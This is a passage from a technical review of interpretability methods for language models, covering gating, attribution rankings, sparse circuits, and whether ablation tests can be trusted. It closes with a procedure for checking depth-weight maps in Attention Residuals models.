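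The gates can also separate two abilities that a task combines, such as learning what to do with a word from examples in the prompt and learning it from an instruction. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on five tasks to disable one ability and keep the other, then tested them on a sixth task, making plurals. Gates that targeted instructions cut accuracy from instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy from examples fell only to 92%. Gates that targeted examples were less selective, cutting accuracy from examples to 0% but also reducing accuracy from instructions to 21%. Because the gates were not fitted to the sixth task, these results are stronger evidence than an ablation on a task they were fitted to.

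### Ranking all components together

A penalty produces one set of components, and its size depends on the strength of the penalty. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking instead, from which one can read off a set of any size. The method gives each component a score $s_i$. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$ and sets the gates to

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

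where the constant $c_k$ makes the gates sum to $k$. Three components with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get gates of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 when the budget is 1, and 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45 when it is 2. Every gate opens further as the budget grows, so the sets nest inside each other like Russian dolls. The further a gate closes, the more the method patches in the component's activation from another prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

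Arora and colleagues tested the rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps only the top-ranked components, patches the rest and measures what fraction of the margin between the right and wrong answers remains. The score is the area under the curve that plots this fraction against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. When ranking connections between components, their method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

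These scores would be about 1 if the selected components reproduced the full model's margin at every size. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, as C alone did in the worked example, so the scores do not measure faithfulness in the usual sense. The method is very good at leaving out components that work against the answer. That is useful for improving the answer, but an auditor also needs to know about the opposing components, because they helped to determine what the model did.

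Arora and colleagues note that the margin is unbounded and that large sets dominate the score, so they add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the right answer beats the wrong one and gives small sets more influence. They compare their method with integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. On compactness, their method was sometimes ahead and sometimes slightly behind, depending on the type of component. A variant that trained more often on small budgets beat integrated gradients. The improvement in finding small sets is therefore more modest than the benchmark score suggests.

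Older mask-learning methods need a separate mask for each level of sparsity. Training a full range of masks took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution, and the results were worse overall.

Weak gradient-based methods ranked attention heads in much the same order as Matryoshka attribution did, but they ranked the MLPs differently. A method that needs little compute and works well for heads could therefore still give wrong results about which layers matter.

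### Learning which heads' attention to trust

Gates set the attention weights aside and measure components directly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the weights and use ablations to learn how to read them. Their method, AT2, finds which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer. It gives every attention head one coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ and scores a part $j$ of the prompt by

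$$\tau_j = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, A_{l,h}(j),$$

where $A_{l,h}(j)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to $j$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If all the coefficients were equal, this would be the usual practice of averaging attention over heads.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of each prompt 32 times. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how these removals changed the probability of the answer. The 64,000 ablated runs only have to be done once, and explaining a new answer afterwards takes less than half as long as a single run of the model.

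In tests on three language models, covering summaries, question answering and answers that followed written-out reasoning, AT2 consistently beat both the plain average of attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as running many new ablations for every answer. It succeeded even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which the plain average did very badly. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

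This result helps to explain the earlier dispute over attention. The attention weights contained enough information to predict the ablation results, but only after other ablations had shown which heads' weights to rely on, which the weights alone could not show.

But a large coefficient doesn't mean that a head is important, because AT2 uses heads to indicate which words are influential and doesn't test the heads themselves. Suppose a head attends to exactly the words that influence the model's output, but later layers don't use the head's output. Its attention would still predict which words change the model's output when removed, so AT2 would give it a large coefficient.

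The same idea could be applied to depth with one coefficient $\theta_t$ for each reading sublayer $t$, so that the score of source $i$ becomes $\sum_t \theta_t\, \alpha_{t,i}$. Ablations would then determine the weight of each read. This would save little computation for Kimi K3, because masking each of its nine sources takes only nine runs per prompt. If training took 64,000 runs, it would need about 7,100 prompts to break even with masking. A 24-layer model that uses full Attention Residuals has 49 sources, so it would need about 1,300.

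### Removing attention edges after training

Another approach changes the model so that fewer components take part. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further train a finished language model to use as few attention edges as possible. An edge carries information from one token to another through one head. Each edge has a random on–off switch, whose probability of being on depends on the same query and key that determine the attention weight. An edge that is off passes on nothing, like a token with zero entmax weight.

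Training minimises the expected number of edges subject to a limit on the loss. The method removes edges more aggressively when the loss is below the limit and less aggressively when it is above. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. Draye and colleagues set the limits slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo, so their description of the original loss as preserved is nearly right.

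They then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They patched each head separately, ranked the heads by effect, and kept the top ones while freezing the rest. On a letter-copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. On standard tests such as working out which person in a sentence receives something, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

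The large reduction in edges and the smaller one in heads both help an auditor. Edges that are off have exactly zero effect, so the auditor doesn't need to test them. Skipping them cut the time per prompt from several hours to several minutes in one type of analysis, which traces how features in different layers influence each other.

But Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by patching, not by attention weight. Their results show that fewer heads matter in the sparse models, but not that one could have found those heads by looking at which edges remained. A head with many active edges may still have little effect on a given answer, and only patching would reveal that.

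The ranking also scores each head while all the others are present, which is the weakness Michel and colleagues found. If two heads can replace each other, both score low, and the procedure may have to keep many less useful heads before it reaches either. The original GPT-2 therefore needed at most 61 heads. If the original has more heads that can replace each other, part of the difference between 61 and 9 comes from the search procedure.

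### Models with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) go further and make the model's parameters sparse. "Weight" here means a parameter, which stays the same for every input, not an attention weight. After every training step, they set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models about 1 in 1,000 parameters is non-zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

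They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they learned on–off gates for individual neurons and channels, and replaced each one that was off with its average activation. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predict text equally well.

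In the circuit for quotation marks, for example, one neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 9 connections, few enough for a person to check each one.

Gao and colleagues found that the circuit was sufficient, because keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and also necessary, because removing it from an otherwise intact model ruined performance. The removal test provides evidence, which Causal Head Gating lacks, that no completely separate circuit could have done the task, since such a circuit would normally have kept working after the first was removed. The test cannot rule out alternatives that share some parts with the circuit they found.

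In another circuit, which counts how deeply a list is nested, a reader of the final diagram would attribute the count to layer 2 alone, although the trained model also used layer 3. Attention sublayers in both layers write the count to the same channel. Their outputs rise and fall together, and part of layer 3 does essentially the same computation as layer 2. To simplify the description, Gao and colleagues deleted layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate, after checking that layer 3 added little of its own. They warn that rescaling can conceal real complexity.

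The best evidence for this account of the circuit is that it correctly predicted an odd failure, which an incorrect account would probably not have done. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model does fail in this way, and so do dense models of similar ability.

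Gao and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their tests. They replace each component left out of a circuit with its average value, which is a lenient test. Any value the component normally takes should also work as a replacement, but that test is much harder for the circuits to pass. They also rescale and shift the logits after pruning, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

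Finding a circuit for one task also reveals little about what its parts do elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single parameters across ordinary text. They removed one parameter at a time, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a short program. A description passed if restoring the parameter only where it applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the parameter everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The description also had to keep working on new text.

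About 15% of the non-zero parameters sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the remaining connections still have no accurate short description. Someone could therefore fully understand a parameter's role in one circuit and still be wrong about when else it matters.

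### Whose heads are they?

A circuit found in a sparse model describes that model and may not describe the original. Draye and colleagues compare the number of heads in each circuit, 9 in the sparse model and 61 in the original GPT-2. To learn something about the original, we would also need to know whether the 9 heads are among the 61 and have the same function in both models. Further training could have moved a function from one head to another without changing the loss, and Draye and colleagues describe the model as reorganising its connections.

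The problem is greater for Gao and colleagues' models, which are trained from scratch rather than adapted from an existing model. They also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match leading systems.

To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at every sublayer. They could change one understandable channel in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change, from a line that ends in a newline to one that ends in a colon, had a weaker effect.

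This is the right kind of test because it intervenes on the model one wants to explain. But it covers only two tasks in a single four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. It also shows only that the translated change has the expected effect. The dense model could respond to that change even if it normally computes the answer in a different way.

The same caution would apply to a model with depth weights. A developer could penalise non-zero depth weights in a trained model while keeping the loss under a limit, much as Draye and colleagues did with attention edges. The resulting model might use only two or three sources per read and perform almost as well. Before using its depth weights to explain the original model, the developer would have to mask the same sources in the original and find the same effects.

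## How far can ablation be trusted as the test?

When a depth weight and an ablation disagree, the ablation may be misleading. A large effect can come from a replacement value that disrupts the model, and a small effect can come from other components compensating for the loss. Small effects are the bigger problem for depth, because several layers may supply the same information. So if removing a highly weighted layer changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the weight is wrong.

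### What to put in a source's place

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) say they think ablation should measure how well the model could have done without a component. Replacing a component's output can hurt the model by deleting information that later layers needed, and also by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed. Spoofing may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. The replacement may also conflict with what the other components computed and produce activations that never occurred in training.

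The common replacements test different things:

| Replacement | What a change in the output shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The later layers rely on getting some output here | The component may never output anything close to zero |
| Average over many prompts | The output depends on something that varies between those prompts | The average may match no real prompt |
| Output from a random prompt | The same, with a value the component really produces | The value may carry a definite wrong answer |
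| Output from a matched prompt | The output depends on what differs between the two prompts | Someone has to design suitable pairs |
| Masked source, rescaled weights | A sublayer depends on reading this source directly | Other sources may hold the same content |

The choice of prompts matters as much as the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a layer's output with an average or a resampled output removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt asks for a landmark's city, the average output of layer 12 may still contain the information that the answer is a city, and later layers can use it. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that layer 12 played no part in recognising the type of question.

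Li and Janson estimated how much of the measured damage is spoofing, using GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For each attention head and MLP, they searched for the constant replacement vector that did the least damage. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or resampled outputs must be spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampled outputs and 33% as much as the average, so most of the damage these three standard methods measured was spoofing.

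The choice also changes which components look important. Rankings from zero ablation correlated at 0.59 with rankings from matched prompts. The correlation was about 0.83 for averages and resampled outputs, and 0.91 for the best constant. But the best constant makes a component look as dispensable as possible. If most prompts in the set have the same answer, the constant can encode that answer.

Masking a source and rescaling the other weights, as Javadov did, looks different from all of these, but it is also a replacement. If source $s$ has weight $a_s$, the rescaled mix is

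$$\frac{1}{1-a_s}\sum_{i \ne s} a_i v_i \;=\; \sum_{i \ne s} a_i v_i + a_s \bar v, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_{i \ne s} a_i v_i}{1 - a_s}.$$

Masking source $s$ at one sublayer's read gives that sublayer the input it would have received if $s$ had been the weighted average of the other sources. In Attention Residuals, replacing the source with zeros at that read has the same effect after normalisation. The mask can still produce an input unlike those in training, especially in early layers, which have few sources.

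Replacing a source's output with an average or with its output on another prompt changes its key and therefore its attention weight, so the experimenter has to choose between keeping the original weights and recomputing them. Keeping them tests only the source's content, while recomputing them also includes the source's effect on the weights on every other source.

### Removing a signal or reversing it

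Ablation can also do more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the attribute asserted. They placed every possible replacement for a neuron's activation on one scale, the dose $\lambda$:

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big[a(x) - a(x')\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation on the statement in question and $a(x')$ the activation on its partner. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

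Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Measured from the midpoint of 3, its signal is +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero makes the signal −3 on both. This reverses the signal on the true statement, pushing it well past the value that would indicate "false", and triples the signal on the false statement. An average over both might therefore show little change. Setting the neuron to 3 would have removed the signal from both.

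A layer's output is a vector with many such signals, so no single number describes how much ablation changes it. But the example suggests that, as a precaution, one should move a source towards its value on a matched prompt in several steps and check that the output changes smoothly.

### Later components that respond to the loss

McGrath and colleagues made an early measurement of self-repair in 2023. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training, so dropout can't explain the self-repair.

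A year later, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. It was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the ablation removed on the next. Rushing and Nanda thought ablation could still distinguish most of the important heads from the unimportant ones, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, but that it might misclassify borderline cases.

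"Repair" is a misleading word for some of this. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though the later component hasn't taken over any of the first one's function.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict on a statement. They intervened on these neurons at different strengths and measured the contribution of 81 later components, such as single neurons. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those lines sloped against the original signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted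 the results at strengths in between. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

The straight lines hold only between the two natural values of the activation. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ elsewhere. But if this account also applies to depth, a source can have a high weight and contribute a lot but still have a small total effect, because a later layer cancels most of its contribution on every run.

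A layer seems to routinely compensate for changes in the one before it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied seven families of models and found that in five of them, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and after a layer was removed, the next one often wrote in the same direction as the missing output. Removing layer 12 from such a model therefore measures layer 12's contribution together with layer 13's response to losing it. These models had ordinary residual streams, and a model that can instead give layer 12 a low weight may correct it less.

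Real backups also exist. GPT-2 has three heads that normally copy the right name in the two-person sentences, and earlier researchers had identified eight others that can do so when the three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then by how much that effect grows once the three main heads are gone. The chance that a backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head was 0.60 in the first ranking and 0.94 in the second, so the backups stood out only under joint ablation. The 0.60 is still slightly better than chance, although the paper describes the backups as near the bottom of the first ranking.

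### Repair by normalisation

Normalisation can hide a loss even if no later layer responds, because removing a component can shorten the vector, and RMSNorm then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda measured how often this shortening occurs for one head in a small model, using the 2% of tokens where the head supported the right answer most. Ablating the head shortened the final vector on 91% of these tokens when its output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% with an average and 100% with zeros. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though that head had been supporting the answer.

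One rough estimate, across several models, is that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% of the response they examined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns the logit of a single token and the second concerns how much the margin between true and false answers depends on particular later components.

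Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor from the original run. In Attention Residuals, a rescaled mask is no better than zero ablation in this respect, so the experimenter has to keep the original divisor.

### Repair by softmax

A softmax can hide a loss in the same read where it occurs. Suppose layers 11 and 12 both supply the evidence for "Rome", each with a score of 3, while layer 3 supplies none and has a score of 0. Count the evidence as 1, 1 and 0:

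| Masked | Weight of layer 11 | Weight of layer 12 | Weight of layer 3 | Evidence in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Layer 11 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Layer 12 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either layer alone causes a drop of about 0.02, but removing both causes a drop of 0.98. The weights correctly show that the sublayer took its evidence from these two layers in equal parts, but someone who tested one layer at a time would conclude that the weights were wrong about both.

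Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, identified this problem in attention over tokens and showed that gradients suffer from it too. If source $j$ has weight $s_j$ and would contribute $c_j$ to the output at full weight, the gradient for its score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k\Big).$$

When all the heavily weighted sources contribute the same amount, the bracket is close to zero. In the example, the gradient is 0.012 for each of layers 11 and 12, which have the evidence, and −0.024 for layer 3, which has none. By this measure, layer 3 matters twice as much as either of the other two.

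Edin and colleagues looked for the effect in language models by removing the two highest attention scores separately and then together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals. They kept the rest of the model fixed, so no later layer could have caused the difference. They looked only at cases where several positions contributed substantially, so the result can't be used to estimate how often duplicates occur overall.

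Their method, GIM, changes how gradients pass backwards through the model. It makes the softmax less sharp during this backward pass, holds the normalisation divisor fixed, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. They tested the resulting scores by deletion. Comprehensiveness is the average share of the output lost as one removes words from the top of the ranking, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the same average when one starts from the bottom, and it should be low. These are some of their results on a fact-checking task, where AttnLRP is the strongest earlier method:

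| Model | Measure | Gradient × input | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Comprehensiveness | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sufficiency | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Comprehensiveness | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Sufficiency | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

GIM did much better than the simple gradient and scored best in most comparisons across seven models and six datasets, but its lead over AttnLRP was often small. In finding important internal components instead of words, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones.

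The results don't establish that the softmax change works by undoing self-repair, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge, because a less sharp softmax alters the gradients in other ways. In the example above, the temperature they used nearly doubles the gradients for all three layers, so layer 3 still has the largest. This read would count for more relative to other reads, but the ranking of the layers within it wouldn't improve.

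Edin and colleagues also argue that if two soldiers fire at a prisoner and either shot would have killed him, both are responsible, even though he would have died if only one had fired. Similarly, they would credit components that were already contributing before an ablation, but not backups that start only after it. By that standard, weights of 0.49 and 0.49 describe the example better than single ablations do. But someone who plans to delete layer 12 needs to know what the ablation shows, which is that the model would still output "Rome".

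### Skipping and swapping layers

Ordinary transformers work surprisingly well with whole layers removed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites experiments in which others skipped single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept working unless the change involved the first or last layers. Another group removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a broad test of knowledge, but a larger loss on mathematics.

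Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in turn, mostly on ten school mathematics problems, and measured how much every later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens, though it still affected the prediction for the current token. They concluded that the layers in the second half mostly refine the current prediction in small, largely independent steps.

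This seems to conflict with the strong compensation that McGrath and colleagues found, some of it in the second half of their model. But both results can be right, because Csordás and colleagues measured the change in a layer's whole output, while McGrath and colleagues followed one logit. A change that is small relative to the whole output vector can still be large in the direction that affects that logit.

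Removing a single layer often has a weak effect because each layer changes the output only slightly. If ten layers each add 0.5 to the margin between "Rome" and "Paris", removing any one of them lowers the margin from 5 to 4.5 and the answer stays the same. All ten layers contribute to the answer, so it didn't come from any one of them. If neighbouring layers can also be swapped without much harm, attributing an output to layer 12 instead of layer 11 may not mean much.

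Models with depth weights may be less redundant. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters in shapes from shallow and wide to deep and narrow. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss of ordinary transformers from 2.759 to 2.782 but lowered the loss of full Attention Residuals from 2.751 to 2.718. They also report that the deep layers stayed more distinct from one another with Attention Residuals. Single ablations should then be more informative in these models than in ordinary ones. This advantage may not extend to Kimi K3, because it uses Block AttnRes, whose loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715) and higher at 32 (2.730).

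### A procedure for testing a depth-weight map

The following test avoids most of these problems and is affordable for a model with around nine sources per read.

1. Choose one read, such as the last, and record its weights separately for each of a few hundred prompts. Measure effects on the margin between the answer and a chosen rival.
2. Build a control from weights that carry no information about the prompt. The simplest way is to give each prompt the weights recorded on a different prompt. The average map is a second control.
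3. Mask each source at that read, then every pair. Nine sources need 9 single and 36 paired runs per prompt. Run each mask once normally and once with the other weights and the normalisation divisor held fixed. A pair whose joint effect is much larger than the sum of its single effects probably holds duplicate information.
4. Repeat the single tests by patching in each source's output from a matched prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum.
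5. Compute the rank correlation between weights and the size of the effects on each prompt, then average over prompts.
6. Remove sources in order of weight and plot the margin after each removal. Compare this deletion curve with the curves for a random order, for the order of the control weights, and for removing the nearest sources first.
7. Remove the low-weight sources together, in many different combinations.
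8. Repeat everything on models trained from several random seeds.

The second method in step 4 matters because methods can disagree badly. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two standard methods of approximating the effect of patching, and the two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Because removing anything does some damage, they also compared removing important components with removing randomly chosen ones of the same number and type.

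Another of their controls, measuring the damage to other tasks, would be worth adding. Across six tasks and five models, removing the attention heads and MLPs selected for one task damaged other tasks about as much as the selected task. By one of the two methods, the difference was 0.7 percentage points. A source whose removal ruins every prompt may be essential to the model, but it doesn't explain why this prompt produced "Rome".

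Step 5 has to average over prompts because nine sources are too few for a reliable result on one prompt. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of nine items has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Over 200 independent prompts, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.025. But prompts aren't independent if the model gives the most weight to the same depths every time, so the comparison with the swapped maps matters more than the correlation. With sparse weights, the tester should leave out sources with zero weight, because their weights would agree with the ablation automatically and inflate the score.

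The baselines in step 6 guard against reading too much into concentration alone. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) reports that in one model with Attention Residuals, the top source received an average weight of 0.643, compared with 0.245 if all sources had been weighted equally. The weight is clearly concentrated, but a rule that always picks the nearest source might identify the same one. One can also draw the curve in reverse by starting with everything masked and restoring the top sources first. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) used both curves for speech recognition in *Listening with Attention*, and they regard the curves as proxy evidence, not proof of what caused an output.

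Step 7 follows a requirement from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). If parts of a model are unimportant, it should be possible to remove any combination of them, to any degree. Removing them all at once can hide two opposing effects that cancel, so the paper tests random combinations and searches for the most damaging one. Seven low-weight sources have only 127 combinations, so a tester could test them all.

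The map would count as faithful for that read if the sources with the most weight on a prompt were also the ones whose removal, alone or together, changed its answer most. Masking and patching would both have to show this, and removing any combination of low-weight sources should change the answer little. The result would also have to recur in most of the trained models, though the top layers could differ between them. The weights would have to predict the effects of removal clearly better than the controls do. If those effects correlated at 0.6 with a prompt's own weights and 0.55 with another prompt's, the weights would mostly reflect a fixed preference for certain depths. If the second correlation were only 0.2, that would be good evidence that the weights explain individual outputs.

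Some failures would count more than others. A source with low weight but a large effect under both masking and patching is strong evidence against the map. A high-weight source with no effect counts against the map only if removing it still changes nothing after its likely substitutes are also removed. Even a map that passes covers only one read, so to claim that "Rome" came from layer 12, a tester would have to repeat the interventions everywhere the model uses layer 12's output.
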